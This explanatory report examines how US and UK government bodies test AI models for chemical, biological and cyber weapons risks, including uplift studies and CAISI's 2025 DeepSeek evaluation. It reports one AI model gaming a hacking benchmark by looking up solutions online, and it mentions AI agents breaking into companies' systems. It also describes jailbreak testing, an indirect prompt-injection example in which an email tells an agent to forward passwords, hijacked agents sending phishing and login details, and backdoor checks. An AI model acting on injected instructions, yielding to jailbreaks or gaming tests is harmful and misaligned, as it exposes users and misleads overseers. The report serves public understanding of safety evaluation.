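# Adversary-Centered and Actor-Neutral Government Testing of AI for Weapons Risks

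## What does it mean to test AI for weapons risks with or without an adversary in mind?

Several governments test artificial intelligence (AI) models to find out whether they could help someone build or use a weapon. Most of these models are large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which can also write software and operate other programs. Government testers give a model questions and tasks, score what it produces, and compare the scores with those of human experts or earlier models. They often test a model before its developer releases it. In the United States, this early access depends on voluntary agreements with developers, though anyone can test a model that is already public.

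Governments differ in whether they test AI for weapons risks with a particular adversary in mind. Adversary-centered testing focuses on a named rival state's models, its progress relative to the testing country's, or what it could gain. Actor-neutral testing starts from what a model enables and how severe the harm could be, without naming a country as the source of danger. Analysts use these labels, but the institutes that run the tests do not, and each institute does some of both kinds of testing.

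### The testing bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US testing body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By November 2026 it had changed its name again, as its web page title shows (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*), but most of its published assessments carry the name CAISI.

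The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems (the most capable of their time) on a budget about eight times the $10 million a year that CAISI receives.

The US centre founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network brings together the institutes of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. They work on shared evaluation methods, and in July 2026 they finished their first guidance document, which AISI's *International evaluation best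 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.

### Why these weapons

The need for expertise has long been one of the barriers to causing mass harm through chemistry, biology, nuclear physics or computer intrusion, and a language model can supply that expertise. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it can serve harmless or harmful ends. Engineers who repair software flaws and intruders who exploit them use the same skill to find them, and many laboratory techniques are common to medicine and weapons work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI judged that some of the barriers that had limited risky research to trained specialists were already eroding.

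Officials group most of these dangers under the abbreviation CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Nuclear weapons get less public attention than the abbreviation suggests. They are not among the test domains in UK AISI's report, and the examples of "demonstrable risks" for CAISI to examine in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Secrecy is probably part of the reason. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, while much of what is known about nuclear weapon design is classified, and Commerce told CAISI to coordinate with the Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

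### Capability, safeguards and people

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often with some of its safeguards switched off. The simplest version is a set of questions that a computer can grade. UK AISI also uses long written tasks, such as drafting a laboratory protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment), and agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps on its own, for example inside a simulated computer network. A score from such a test is closer to a lower limit on the model's abilities than an upper one. When UK AISI's staff improved the software around one model, including its instructions and access to tools, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points without any change to the model.

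A safeguard evaluation tests whether a model refuses or blocks harmful requests, including when users try to get round its refusals. Developers train models to refuse, and many also run separate monitoring systems that stop a dangerous answer before the user sees it. UK AISI's testers pose as attackers, look for a jailbreak (a way of phrasing or disguising requests that defeats these defences), and record how long an expert needs to find one. They caution that a model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use.

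Safeguards offer much less protection in an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the trained refusals for little money and turn off any monitoring, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded. For such a model, a capability evaluation run with safeguards off comes closer to measuring what a determined user will have.

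Some tests measure both capability and safeguards. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI built with CAISI. The questions are realistic and ambiguous enough that either an honest chemist or a poisoner might ask them. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models and found that they were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. The models also answered most of the questions that they had flagged as possibly dual-use.

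Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model. A benchmark score is indirect evidence of this because benchmarks don't involve novices, whereas human uplift studies do. In these studies, researchers give one group of people access to the model and withhold it from another, usually dividing them at random, then set both groups the same task and compare how they do. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, contrasts the method with multiple-choice benchmarks, which often leave out the user, and with red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, as UK AISI's do. Red-teaming involves people but often lacks the controls needed to estimate cause and effect reliably.

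Uplift studies are hard to run well. The developer may update the model halfway through, or people in the comparison group may use AI tools anyway. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The organisers did not expect to publish three of the 16, for proprietary or security reasons. Official guidance is still in draft. In November 2026 NIST invited comments, until 22 February, on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered US agencies to use in place of "AI". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA.

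### Uplift depends on who gets the help

A threat actor is the person, group or state that testers assume will misuse a model. Uplift is the increase in that actor's chance of success with the model over what the actor could achieve without it. For an actor *a* and a model *m*:

$$U(a,m) = P(\text{success} \mid a \text{ with } m) - P(\text{success} \mid a \text{ without } m)$$

Both terms on the right depend on the actor, so a model has no single uplift. The second term also depends on what "without" means, since the comparison group could have library access or last year's best chatbot. A new model adds little if an equally capable one is already free to download.

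A model that explains standard laboratory techniques well may considerably help a novice who starts with almost no chance of making a dangerous agent, since lack of know-how is a large part of what stops them. A state weapons laboratory employs people who learned those techniques decades ago. If its chance of success is already 95%, no model can raise it by more than five percentage points, and this one probably won't raise it at all.

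A model might be poor at teaching beginners but good at a narrow research problem, such as predicting how a compound will behave after years in storage. A correct answer is useless to the novice, who has no compound to store, but this may be the last problem the state laboratory has to solve before it has a usable weapon. The model may also help the laboratory more by saving time than by raising its chance of success. If a programme that would have succeeded anyway within ten years now needs only four, testers will measure no uplift unless they define success as success by a certain date.

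This applies less well to cyber attacks. Someone who gets chemistry advice from a model still has to do the lab work, but a model that can run programs can carry out parts of an intrusion itself, so a novice faces fewer practical barriers.

The measured size of an uplift needs the same care. UK AISI found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. That ratio could mean a rise in the success rate from 1% to about 4.5%, or from 30% to about 67%. Writing a feasible protocol also doesn't show that someone could carry it out. Under the title "Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?", Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of transcripts from a 2025 trial in a working laboratory,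 where models frequently gave participants incorrect advice. However, UK AISI says that novices in its internal studies did succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, so the evidence on novices is mixed.

A more basic difficulty with state laboratories is finding representative participants. Paskov and colleagues count it as a threat to a study's validity when the sample differs from the population the decision is about. Most of the studies they covered recruited whoever was convenient, through partner organisations and social media. That can produce passable stand-ins for novices but not for a rival government's weapons scientists, so estimates of what those scientists would gain have to come from experts playing their part, from intelligence, or from argument.

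### Three places where an adversary can enter a test

An adversary may be the developer of the model being tested, the user whose uplift matters to the test, or the competitor against whom testers measure progress. Arden and Belmar are fictional rival states, and Arden's government has a testing institute.

*The adversary as developer.* A company in Belmar publishes an open-weight chatbot, and firms in Arden start to build products on it. Arden's institute downloads the model and looks for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It also tests how readily the model helps with poisons, and finds that the model refuses almost nothing. The people most likely to exploit that are criminals, in Arden or anywhere else, with no connection to Belmar's government.

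An adversary-centered test can treat the adversary as the model's user. For example, a company in Arden asks the institute to examine its new model before release. Arden's intelligence service believes that Belmar's chemical weapons programme has stalled on a production problem. The institute gives a comparable problem to two teams of retired defence chemists, one with the model and one without, and counts the weeks each team needs to solve it. No novices take part, because the test is meant to estimate how much the Arden model would help Belmar's programme.

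*The adversary as competitor.* The institute gives the same biology questions to the best models from both countries. Belmar's newest model scores the same as Arden's leading model did when it was released seven months earlier. The institute therefore reports a capability lag of seven months, which is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival model that performs about as well. The exercise involves no misuse, and the institute could have measured a lag with mathematics problems in the same way.

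Real assessments mix these roles. The U.S. Department of Commerce assigned CAISI to assess "adversary AI systems" and "the state of international AI competition", which treats the adversary as a developer and competitor, but its assignment to examine weapons risks does not specify a country. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes several assessments of models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, two companies in the People's Republic of China (PRC).

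The distinction matters because evidence about one role is weak evidence about another. A finding that a PRC model has poor safeguards helps show what criminals and terrorists can get from it, but has almost no bearing on a weapons programme run by the Chinese state. That programme could obtain a version with no safeguards from a domestic developer, or remove them from any open-weight model, including an American one. A lag in a rival's models is also a poor guide to what its scientists can use today, since they can download open-weight models from the country that is ahead. And a model a year behind the leader may still be able to help a novice with a dangerous task, if the leader could do so a year ago.

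### "Actor-neutral" does not mean actor-free

For every misuse test, testers have to assume how skilled the user is, what equipment and money he has, and that he means harm, or they would have nothing to score. UK AISI based one set of laboratory questions on problems a novice would meet, with photographs and wording that match how a novice would ask for help. For its safeguard tests, it assumes an expert attacker with hours to spend. Neither test names a nationality, but both involve a threat actor, whose skill affects the result at least as much as nationality would. An institute that tests only for novices will overlook a model that helps a state laboratory, whether or not its tests name a state.

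Each approach contains elements of the other. Before the reorganisation of June 2025, the US institute was drafting advice to developers on the risk that their models would be "deliberately misused to cause harm" (NIST, *Guidelines*, 2024). The advice wasn't tied to a particular country, and neither is the novice in DualChem. UK AISI also publishes a lag, which outside estimates put at four to eight months, but it is between open and proprietary models, regardless of where their developers are.

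## How did the United States come to test for adversary advantage?

The US government started testing AI models for weapons risks under President Biden, who in 2023 defined the danger by what a model would let an untrained person do. His administration also worried about rival states but left monitoring them to other offices. In June 2025 the Trump administration gave both jobs to CAISI, though the weapons-testing duty changed little.

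### Non-experts in 2023, "acceleration" in 2024

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that introduced a new category, the dual-use foundation model. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines this as a large general-purpose model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, which would make powerful cyber attacks possible against many targets; and evading human control through deception.

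Only the weapons example specifies a user, an amateur. A model that solved a state laboratory's last production problem but was no use to amateurs would not have fit that example. It could still have met the definition, since the examples follow the words "such as", but the drafters evidently had amateurs in mind. The definition applied regardless of safeguards, so a model that could teach an amateur to make a nerve agent counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

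The principles in Biden's order put little emphasis on rivalry, and he wanted to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors". Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), Biden made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly what a model might do without human direction. They were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two unreleased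 models.

The memorandum's instructions for those tests required the institute to assess whether a model could "accelerate development of biological and/or chemical weapons", and did not mention non-experts. This wording suits a state programme better than the 2023 wording does, because a competent weapons laboratory would mostly save time by using a model. The drafters may not have intended the difference, but it left the institute free to consider any user.

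Biden assigned the job of testing AI models for nuclear and radiological risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration rather than the institute. The agency, part of the Department of Energy, looks after US warheads and could draw on classified threat information. This division of work, along with secrecy, probably explains why Commerce later left nuclear weapons out of CAISI's examples. The nuclear agency had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected data) that might make them more capable. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic espionage, took on classified cyber tests. The institute and two departments had 210 days to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks, including precautions against anyone mistaking a simulation for American weapons development.

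In the same memorandum, Biden warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" and that foreign states almost certainly aimed to obtain American AI for their own security purposes. But he assigned two related tasks to officials outside the AI Safety Institute. He asked the director of the National Economic Council to assess how competitive the American AI industry was, and intelligence officials to improve the detection of foreign threats to it.

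In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brought in experts from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. Before the end of the year it also published results from pre-release tests of two models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it had run jointly with its British counterpart. Both sets of tests covered biology, cyber attacks and software development. The testers compared each model with other recent American ones to see what it added, and included no model from a rival country.

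### Six duties for CAISI

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the institute's conversion into CAISI on 3 June 2025. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", although developers had always been free to refuse the institute's tests. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI six duties:

| Duty | Models concerned | Role of the adversary |
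|---|---|---|
| Develop guidelines on AI security and help industry write voluntary standards | Any | None |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security | Any | None named |
| Assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | US and foreign | Competitor |
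| Assess security flaws and "malign foreign influence" that come with using adversaries' systems, including backdoors | Adversaries' | Developer |
| Work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluations | Any | None named |
| Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and secure US dominance of international AI standards | US | None named; the foreign regulators may be allies |

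Weapons come up only in CAISI's duty to sign agreements and lead unclassified evaluations, where it is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Most of this matches Biden's memorandum. The three subjects appear in the same order, the agreements are still voluntary, the evaluations are still unclassified, and CAISI is still the "primary point of contact" for industry. However, the list no longer includes autonomy or civil rights.

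The word "demonstrable" is new, and Commerce did not define it. Officials probably meant it to exclude dangers they considered speculative, such as a model escaping its operators' control. But the word suits weapons risks poorly, because nobody will let a test go as far as a real attack. Testers can demonstrate only that a model has a relevant skill, and must then argue that the skill would matter. If "demonstrable" required more than that, CAISI could hardly test for biological weapons risks.

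Commerce also did not specify whose misuse counts. A capability that "may pose risks to national security" could help a lone poisoner or a foreign army. The duty also extends to foreign models, so CAISI could ask an American model and a Chinese one the same virology questions under the same duty.

CAISI could carry out all of its adversary duties without asking any questions about weapons. Comparing the capabilities of American and rival systems doesn't have to involve misuse. Measuring the adoption of foreign systems means finding out who uses them and how much, which is closer to market research. Backdoors and foreign influence endanger the model's own users, such as an American electricity company that has built a rival's model into its software.

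Commerce did not ask CAISI to find out how much an American model would help a rival's weapons scientists. CAISI could study that under its general duty on national security risks, but Commerce's statement does not require it to.

CAISI looks for dangers in American models, but it also has an international duty to defend those models against foreign rules it considers unnecessary. If it found a serious weapons risk in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify such a rule.

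### American models as a preview

Seven weeks later the White House published a strategy for AI, the *2025 AI Action Plan*. Its provisions on weapons testing are in the part about international diplomacy and security, next to those on export controls. The government's online outline of the plan gives one aim of that part as "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment".

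The plan splits testing much as the Commerce statement does. CAISI is to work with developers and with agencies that know about weapons and cyber attacks to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. The plan names chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, more types than Commerce did. Separately, CAISI is to look for backdoors, other flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems that Americans use, especially in critical infrastructure. This second task includes the comparisons of capability, adoption and competition, which Commerce had listed as a separate duty. The White House also asked agencies to recruit leading AI researchers and to keep their evaluations up to date.

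Other parts of the plan give CAISI more work on rivals, none of it about weapons. The plan tells CAISI to study whether PRC models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points or censor their answers, and to publish evaluations where appropriate. It also tells CAISI to help gather and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. CAISI published its first assessment of DeepSeek's models about two months after the plan was released.

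The plan also supplies something that the June statement lacks, a reason for one office to do both kinds of testing. Because the United States leads in AI, the White House argued, the risks in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess" before long. Suppose an American model becomes able to guide someone through making a dangerous toxin at time $t$, and rival developers are behind by a lag of $L$. A rival's model should then be able to do the same at about

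$$t + L$$

A weapons test on an American model gives $t$, and a comparison of the two countries' models gives $L$. Testing an unreleased American model can therefore help the model's developer learn which safeguards to strengthen, and help defence officials learn what to prepare for and roughly how long they have.

This warning is useful only while the American lead, $L$, lasts. If a rival catches up, $L$ falls to zero and the warning comes too late to use. A rival could also develop the same dangerous capability in another way, such as through a specialised biology model that no American company has built. $L$ may also differ between tasks, so a lag measured on coding and mathematics could be wrong for toxins.

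The argument is also vague about what happens once an adversary has such a model. A state weapons laboratory would gain little from a model that only helps beginners. A worse outcome might be that the rival's developer releases the model openly, because any amateur could then get it. The threat would again come from non-experts, as in Biden's 2023 order, regardless of the developer's nationality.

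Elsewhere in the plan, the White House encourages American companies to publish open-weight models but leaves the decision to them. Adversaries can download such a model the day it is released. If CAISI tests it only after that, officials learn what rivals already have and get no advance warning.

In its biosecurity provisions, the White House warned that AI could help "malicious actors" make harmful pathogens, and proposed that institutions with federal research funding should use only DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers. These checks could stop an amateur who has to buy DNA, but not a government that can make its own. The provisions also repeat word for word the instruction to build and maintain national security evaluations. The White House therefore gave two justifications for the same tests within a few paragraphs, one about foreign adversaries and one about anyone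 who means harm.

### What the developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024 with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, and promised it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover other frontier developers.

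On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials said they had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. The trade publication MeriTalk identifies these as the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". Testing American models, including those that developers share with CAISI early, therefore helps the government both look for dangers and judge how far ahead of its rivals the country is, as the preview argument requires.

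Little is public about weapons testing under the agreements. The announcement has "national security testing" in its title but mentions no type of weapon. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers had often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies could take part and gave regular feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST did not name the models or the tasks, or say what CAISI found.

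These arrangements are consistent with both serious weapons testing and tests of hacking ability, which was the more pressing worry at the time. Weapons testing calls for models without safeguards and, where the questions themselves would help a weapons maker, classified settings. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was then in talks with US officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 40 evaluations involved chemistry or biology.

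CAISI was more open about Chinese models. NIST published findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that CAISI evaluated in April 2026. CAISI could be more open partly because anyone can download such a model, so the tests involve no confidential access. Publishing a weapons result for an unreleased American model could expose its developer's secrets and show criminals what to ask it. Still, this leaves more on the public record about the dangers of a rival's models than about those of the American models that CAISI sees first.

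### CAISI's mandate at the end of 2026

Competition with China had become an explicit part of CAISI's work by the spring of 2026. Slides from NIST (2026), dated 27 March, list five focus areas:

- supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking strategic competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
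- protecting American AI from adversaries

The list on the slide does not include weapons. The slide is a fair guide to how CAISI wanted to present itself, but it does not define CAISI's mandate. CAISI had not dropped the work, since it announced its national security testing agreements less than six weeks later.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for examining models before release. Developers can volunteer a new model for a 30-day government review before they give it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The NSA leads the work on classified benchmarks for determining which models qualify. The criterion is cyber capability, so a model with alarming biology capabilities but mediocre hacking ability would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service lists NIST as a contributor to a framework for developers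 to disclose their models, but not as the leader of any of the order's tasks. Although the review is voluntary, the Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

On 29 September, technology executives signed the White House accord. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to work with independent auditors on whether their systems behave as intended, and to keep their tools from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. Those promises concern models that misbehave, and have little bearing on a model that follows the instructions of someone who wants to poison people. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

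The same day, Trump signed the order replacing "AI" with "SI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and CAISI became CAISSI. The office's scope did not change. For now, "super intelligence" has the legal definition that "artificial intelligence" had, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, and NIST's website describes CAISSI using the June 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

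The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in early October, may matter more. It has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including biosecurity. Its four leaders come from national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. They include nobody from Commerce and answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said the force's task is to ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World" (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*).

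Meanwhile, CAISSI was losing people and independence. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent director, after one had lasted days and the next a few months, and that the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. In August, members of Congress had begun to ask why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

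The centre seems to have stopped publishing assessments of particular models. The Associated Press went further and wrote that it had stopped publishing its research, which is too strong. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidance on AI agents that take significant actions without being instructed to, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes. That guidance also brought autonomy back into the centre's work, 16 months after Commerce had left it off the list. In November, NIST released its draft on measuring uplift.

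None of these developments requires a developer to submit a model for weapons testing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Congress still drafting legislation. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to strengthen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, take control in January 2027.

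### Did the original mission survive?

Some observers saw the 2025 changes as mostly cosmetic. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson spoke in the week of the announcement, when he had only CAISI's list of duties to judge. He read the list correctly on weapons, and CAISI's later work mostly supports his view. CAISI kept testing models before release and continued TRAINS. DualChem and the uplift draft show that it also still studies how much a model helps a user, without specifying the user's nationality.

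The Congressional Research Service describes "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyber attacks. Autonomy and civil rights disappeared from CAISI's list in 2025, which fits that description. But a chatbot that gives a user a nerve agent recipe fits neither category, because the model is doing what its user wants and nobody is attacking it. The shift could therefore be real without weakening weapons testing.

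The better argument for displacement is that CAISI has limited staff time and money. Its small budget has to cover all six duties, so the time its staff spend measuring China's progress or the spread of Chinese models leaves less for work on toxins. Some of the move towards cyber risks would probably have happened under any president, because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems in 2026. The work on competition is harder to explain by outside events. The administration chose to add it without giving CAISI a budget close to that of its British counterpart.

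Defenders of the centre's closeness to the White House argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, according to the Associated Press. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry. That concern is more serious for weapons tests than for comparisons with China, because almost nobody outside the government and the developer can check a classified test of an unreleased model. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun a mathematics benchmark on a public model and catch a wrong result.

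## What did the 2025 DeepSeek assessment test and find?

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, its first assessment of the Chinese company's models. CAISI measured the models' hacking skill and presented the scores as a comparison between Chinese and American models. It covered harmful biology only in tests of whether the models would refuse a request. CAISI reported no test of whether the models could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and no measurement of uplift.

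Most of the work covered other matters: the models' performance and cost, how easily outsiders could turn them against their own users, how often they repeated Chinese state narratives, and how fast their use was spreading. In the accompanying press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST officials attributed this agenda to the Action Plan's instruction to study PRC models and to the duties Commerce had given CAISI in June.

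### Seven models and 19 benchmarks

CAISI tested three open-weight DeepSeek models. R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before answering. R1-0528 is a May 2025 update to R1, and V3.1 is the newest and most capable of the three.

The four American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were among the best models of the time, GPT-5-mini is a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, and gpt-oss was the only one of the four with open weights. CAISI used different American models for different headline findings, so some of the comparisons are less alike than they look.

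The 19 benchmarks included public benchmarks and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and political narratives.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models' weights itself instead of using the company's online service. The results therefore describe the models without any filters that DeepSeek may add to its own app, and they don't cover how the company handles data sent to its servers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, so CAISI almost certainly had to test those three on the companies' own systems.

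### Behind in hacking, nearly level in science

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where NIST says the American model solved over 20% more tasks in relative terms. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair faults in real software, Ticong gives scores of 63% to 67% for American models such as GPT-5 and 55% for DeepSeek. The American model scoring 67% therefore made about 22% more repairs than DeepSeek.

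The difference was much larger on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden string of text. GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 scored 40%, so GPT-5 solved about 85% more puzzles. The "over 20%" figure is therefore close to the bottom of the range of differences.

Cheating may have slightly raised GPT-5's Cybench score. In a separate analysis of cheating on benchmarks, NIST identified three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench puzzle by finding the solution online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if those runs were included in the DeepSeek comparison and GPT-5 lost credit for a whole puzzle for each one, its score would fall by only 7.5 percentage points and it would still be far ahead.

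In science and mathematics, by contrast, DeepSeek performed "nearly at parity" with the American models, according to *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a brief by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington. Burnham also noted that DeepSeek's newer models far outperformed its older ones.

For chemical and biological weapons, near parity in science matters more than a gap in software repair. The White House's preview argument depends on an American lead, and the American models had almost none on these science questions. However, when every model gets most of the questions right, a benchmark doesn't show differences that harder problems would reveal. Answering exam questions is also very different from solving a production problem in a weapons laboratory.

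### How a cheaper model can cost more

According to NIST's release, one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini.

DeepSeek's list prices were lower, as Ticong explains, but CAISI counted the cost of finishing the work, including retries and calls to other software. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose one model charges $1 per million tokens and uses three million on a task, because its answers are long and it needs two retries, for a total of $3. A second model charges $1.50 per million but uses only 1.3 million tokens, so the same task costs $1.95, or 35% less.

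This is a sensible way to measure cost, but the result depends on which models CAISI paired. The security news site iHLS says CAISI matched them by performance rather than size. Matching by performance is fair to a customer who wants a certain quality of work, but it doesn't show that American models in general were cheaper, since the comparison didn't use GPT-5 itself. CAISI explained its choice and acknowledged the limits of comparing costs directly, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

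The price of an online service also matters less to someone who runs the model on his own computers, since he pays for hardware and electricity instead. The finding was soon out of date, as NIST reported in 2026 that a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was cheaper than the comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

Ticong also reports that DeepSeek's models took 1.7 seconds to respond on average, compared with 1.2 for the leading American models, and could handle only 64,000 tokens of text at once. Response time and the token limit both depend partly on the hardware and settings, so they might differ on another host.

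### Hijacking and jailbreaking

CAISI's security tests covered two kinds of attack, which differ in who the attacker is.

In agent hijacking, an outsider attacks the person using the model. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read suppliers' emails and update its accounts. A criminal sends an email with instructions to forward the company's passwords, and the agent follows the instructions because it cannot reliably distinguish the company's instructions from other text it reads. NIST also calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instructions in data the agent will process instead of giving them to the agent directly.

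With jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who wants the model's help with something harmful.

To test hijacking, CAISI had agents work on ordinary tasks in simulated environments where they came across malicious instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than those running on American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), ran malware or sent out users' login details.

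The underlying rates are more informative than the ratio. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor codes, the temporary numbers used with a password to log in, in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. According to Daily Security Review, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model never did. A company that gave a DeepSeek agent access to its email would have good reason to worry about hijacking.

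But the figure of 12 comes from a comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI claimed only that gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, was at least as robust as all the DeepSeek models. A company choosing between open-weight models would probably have seen a smaller difference.

When CAISI's testers applied a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These figures cover only jailbroken requests, so they do not show how DeepSeek's models respond to malicious requests made without a jailbreak.

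They also measure resistance to one well-known jailbreaking technique. A developer can train a model to recognise that technique without making the model much harder to fool in other ways. Someone who keeps trying new approaches, as UK AISI's testers do, may get past a model that scored 8% in this test.

### What the tests covered on weapons

CAISI said that DeepSeek's models assisted with a majority of malicious requests in domains including harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. Biological misuse appears nowhere else in its published findings. CAISI did not list chemical or nuclear subjects among these domains, although the word "including" means the list may be incomplete.

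The biology requests were part of a safeguard evaluation, so the high compliance rate does not show that the answers would have worked. CAISI published no expert grading of the answers and no uplift study.

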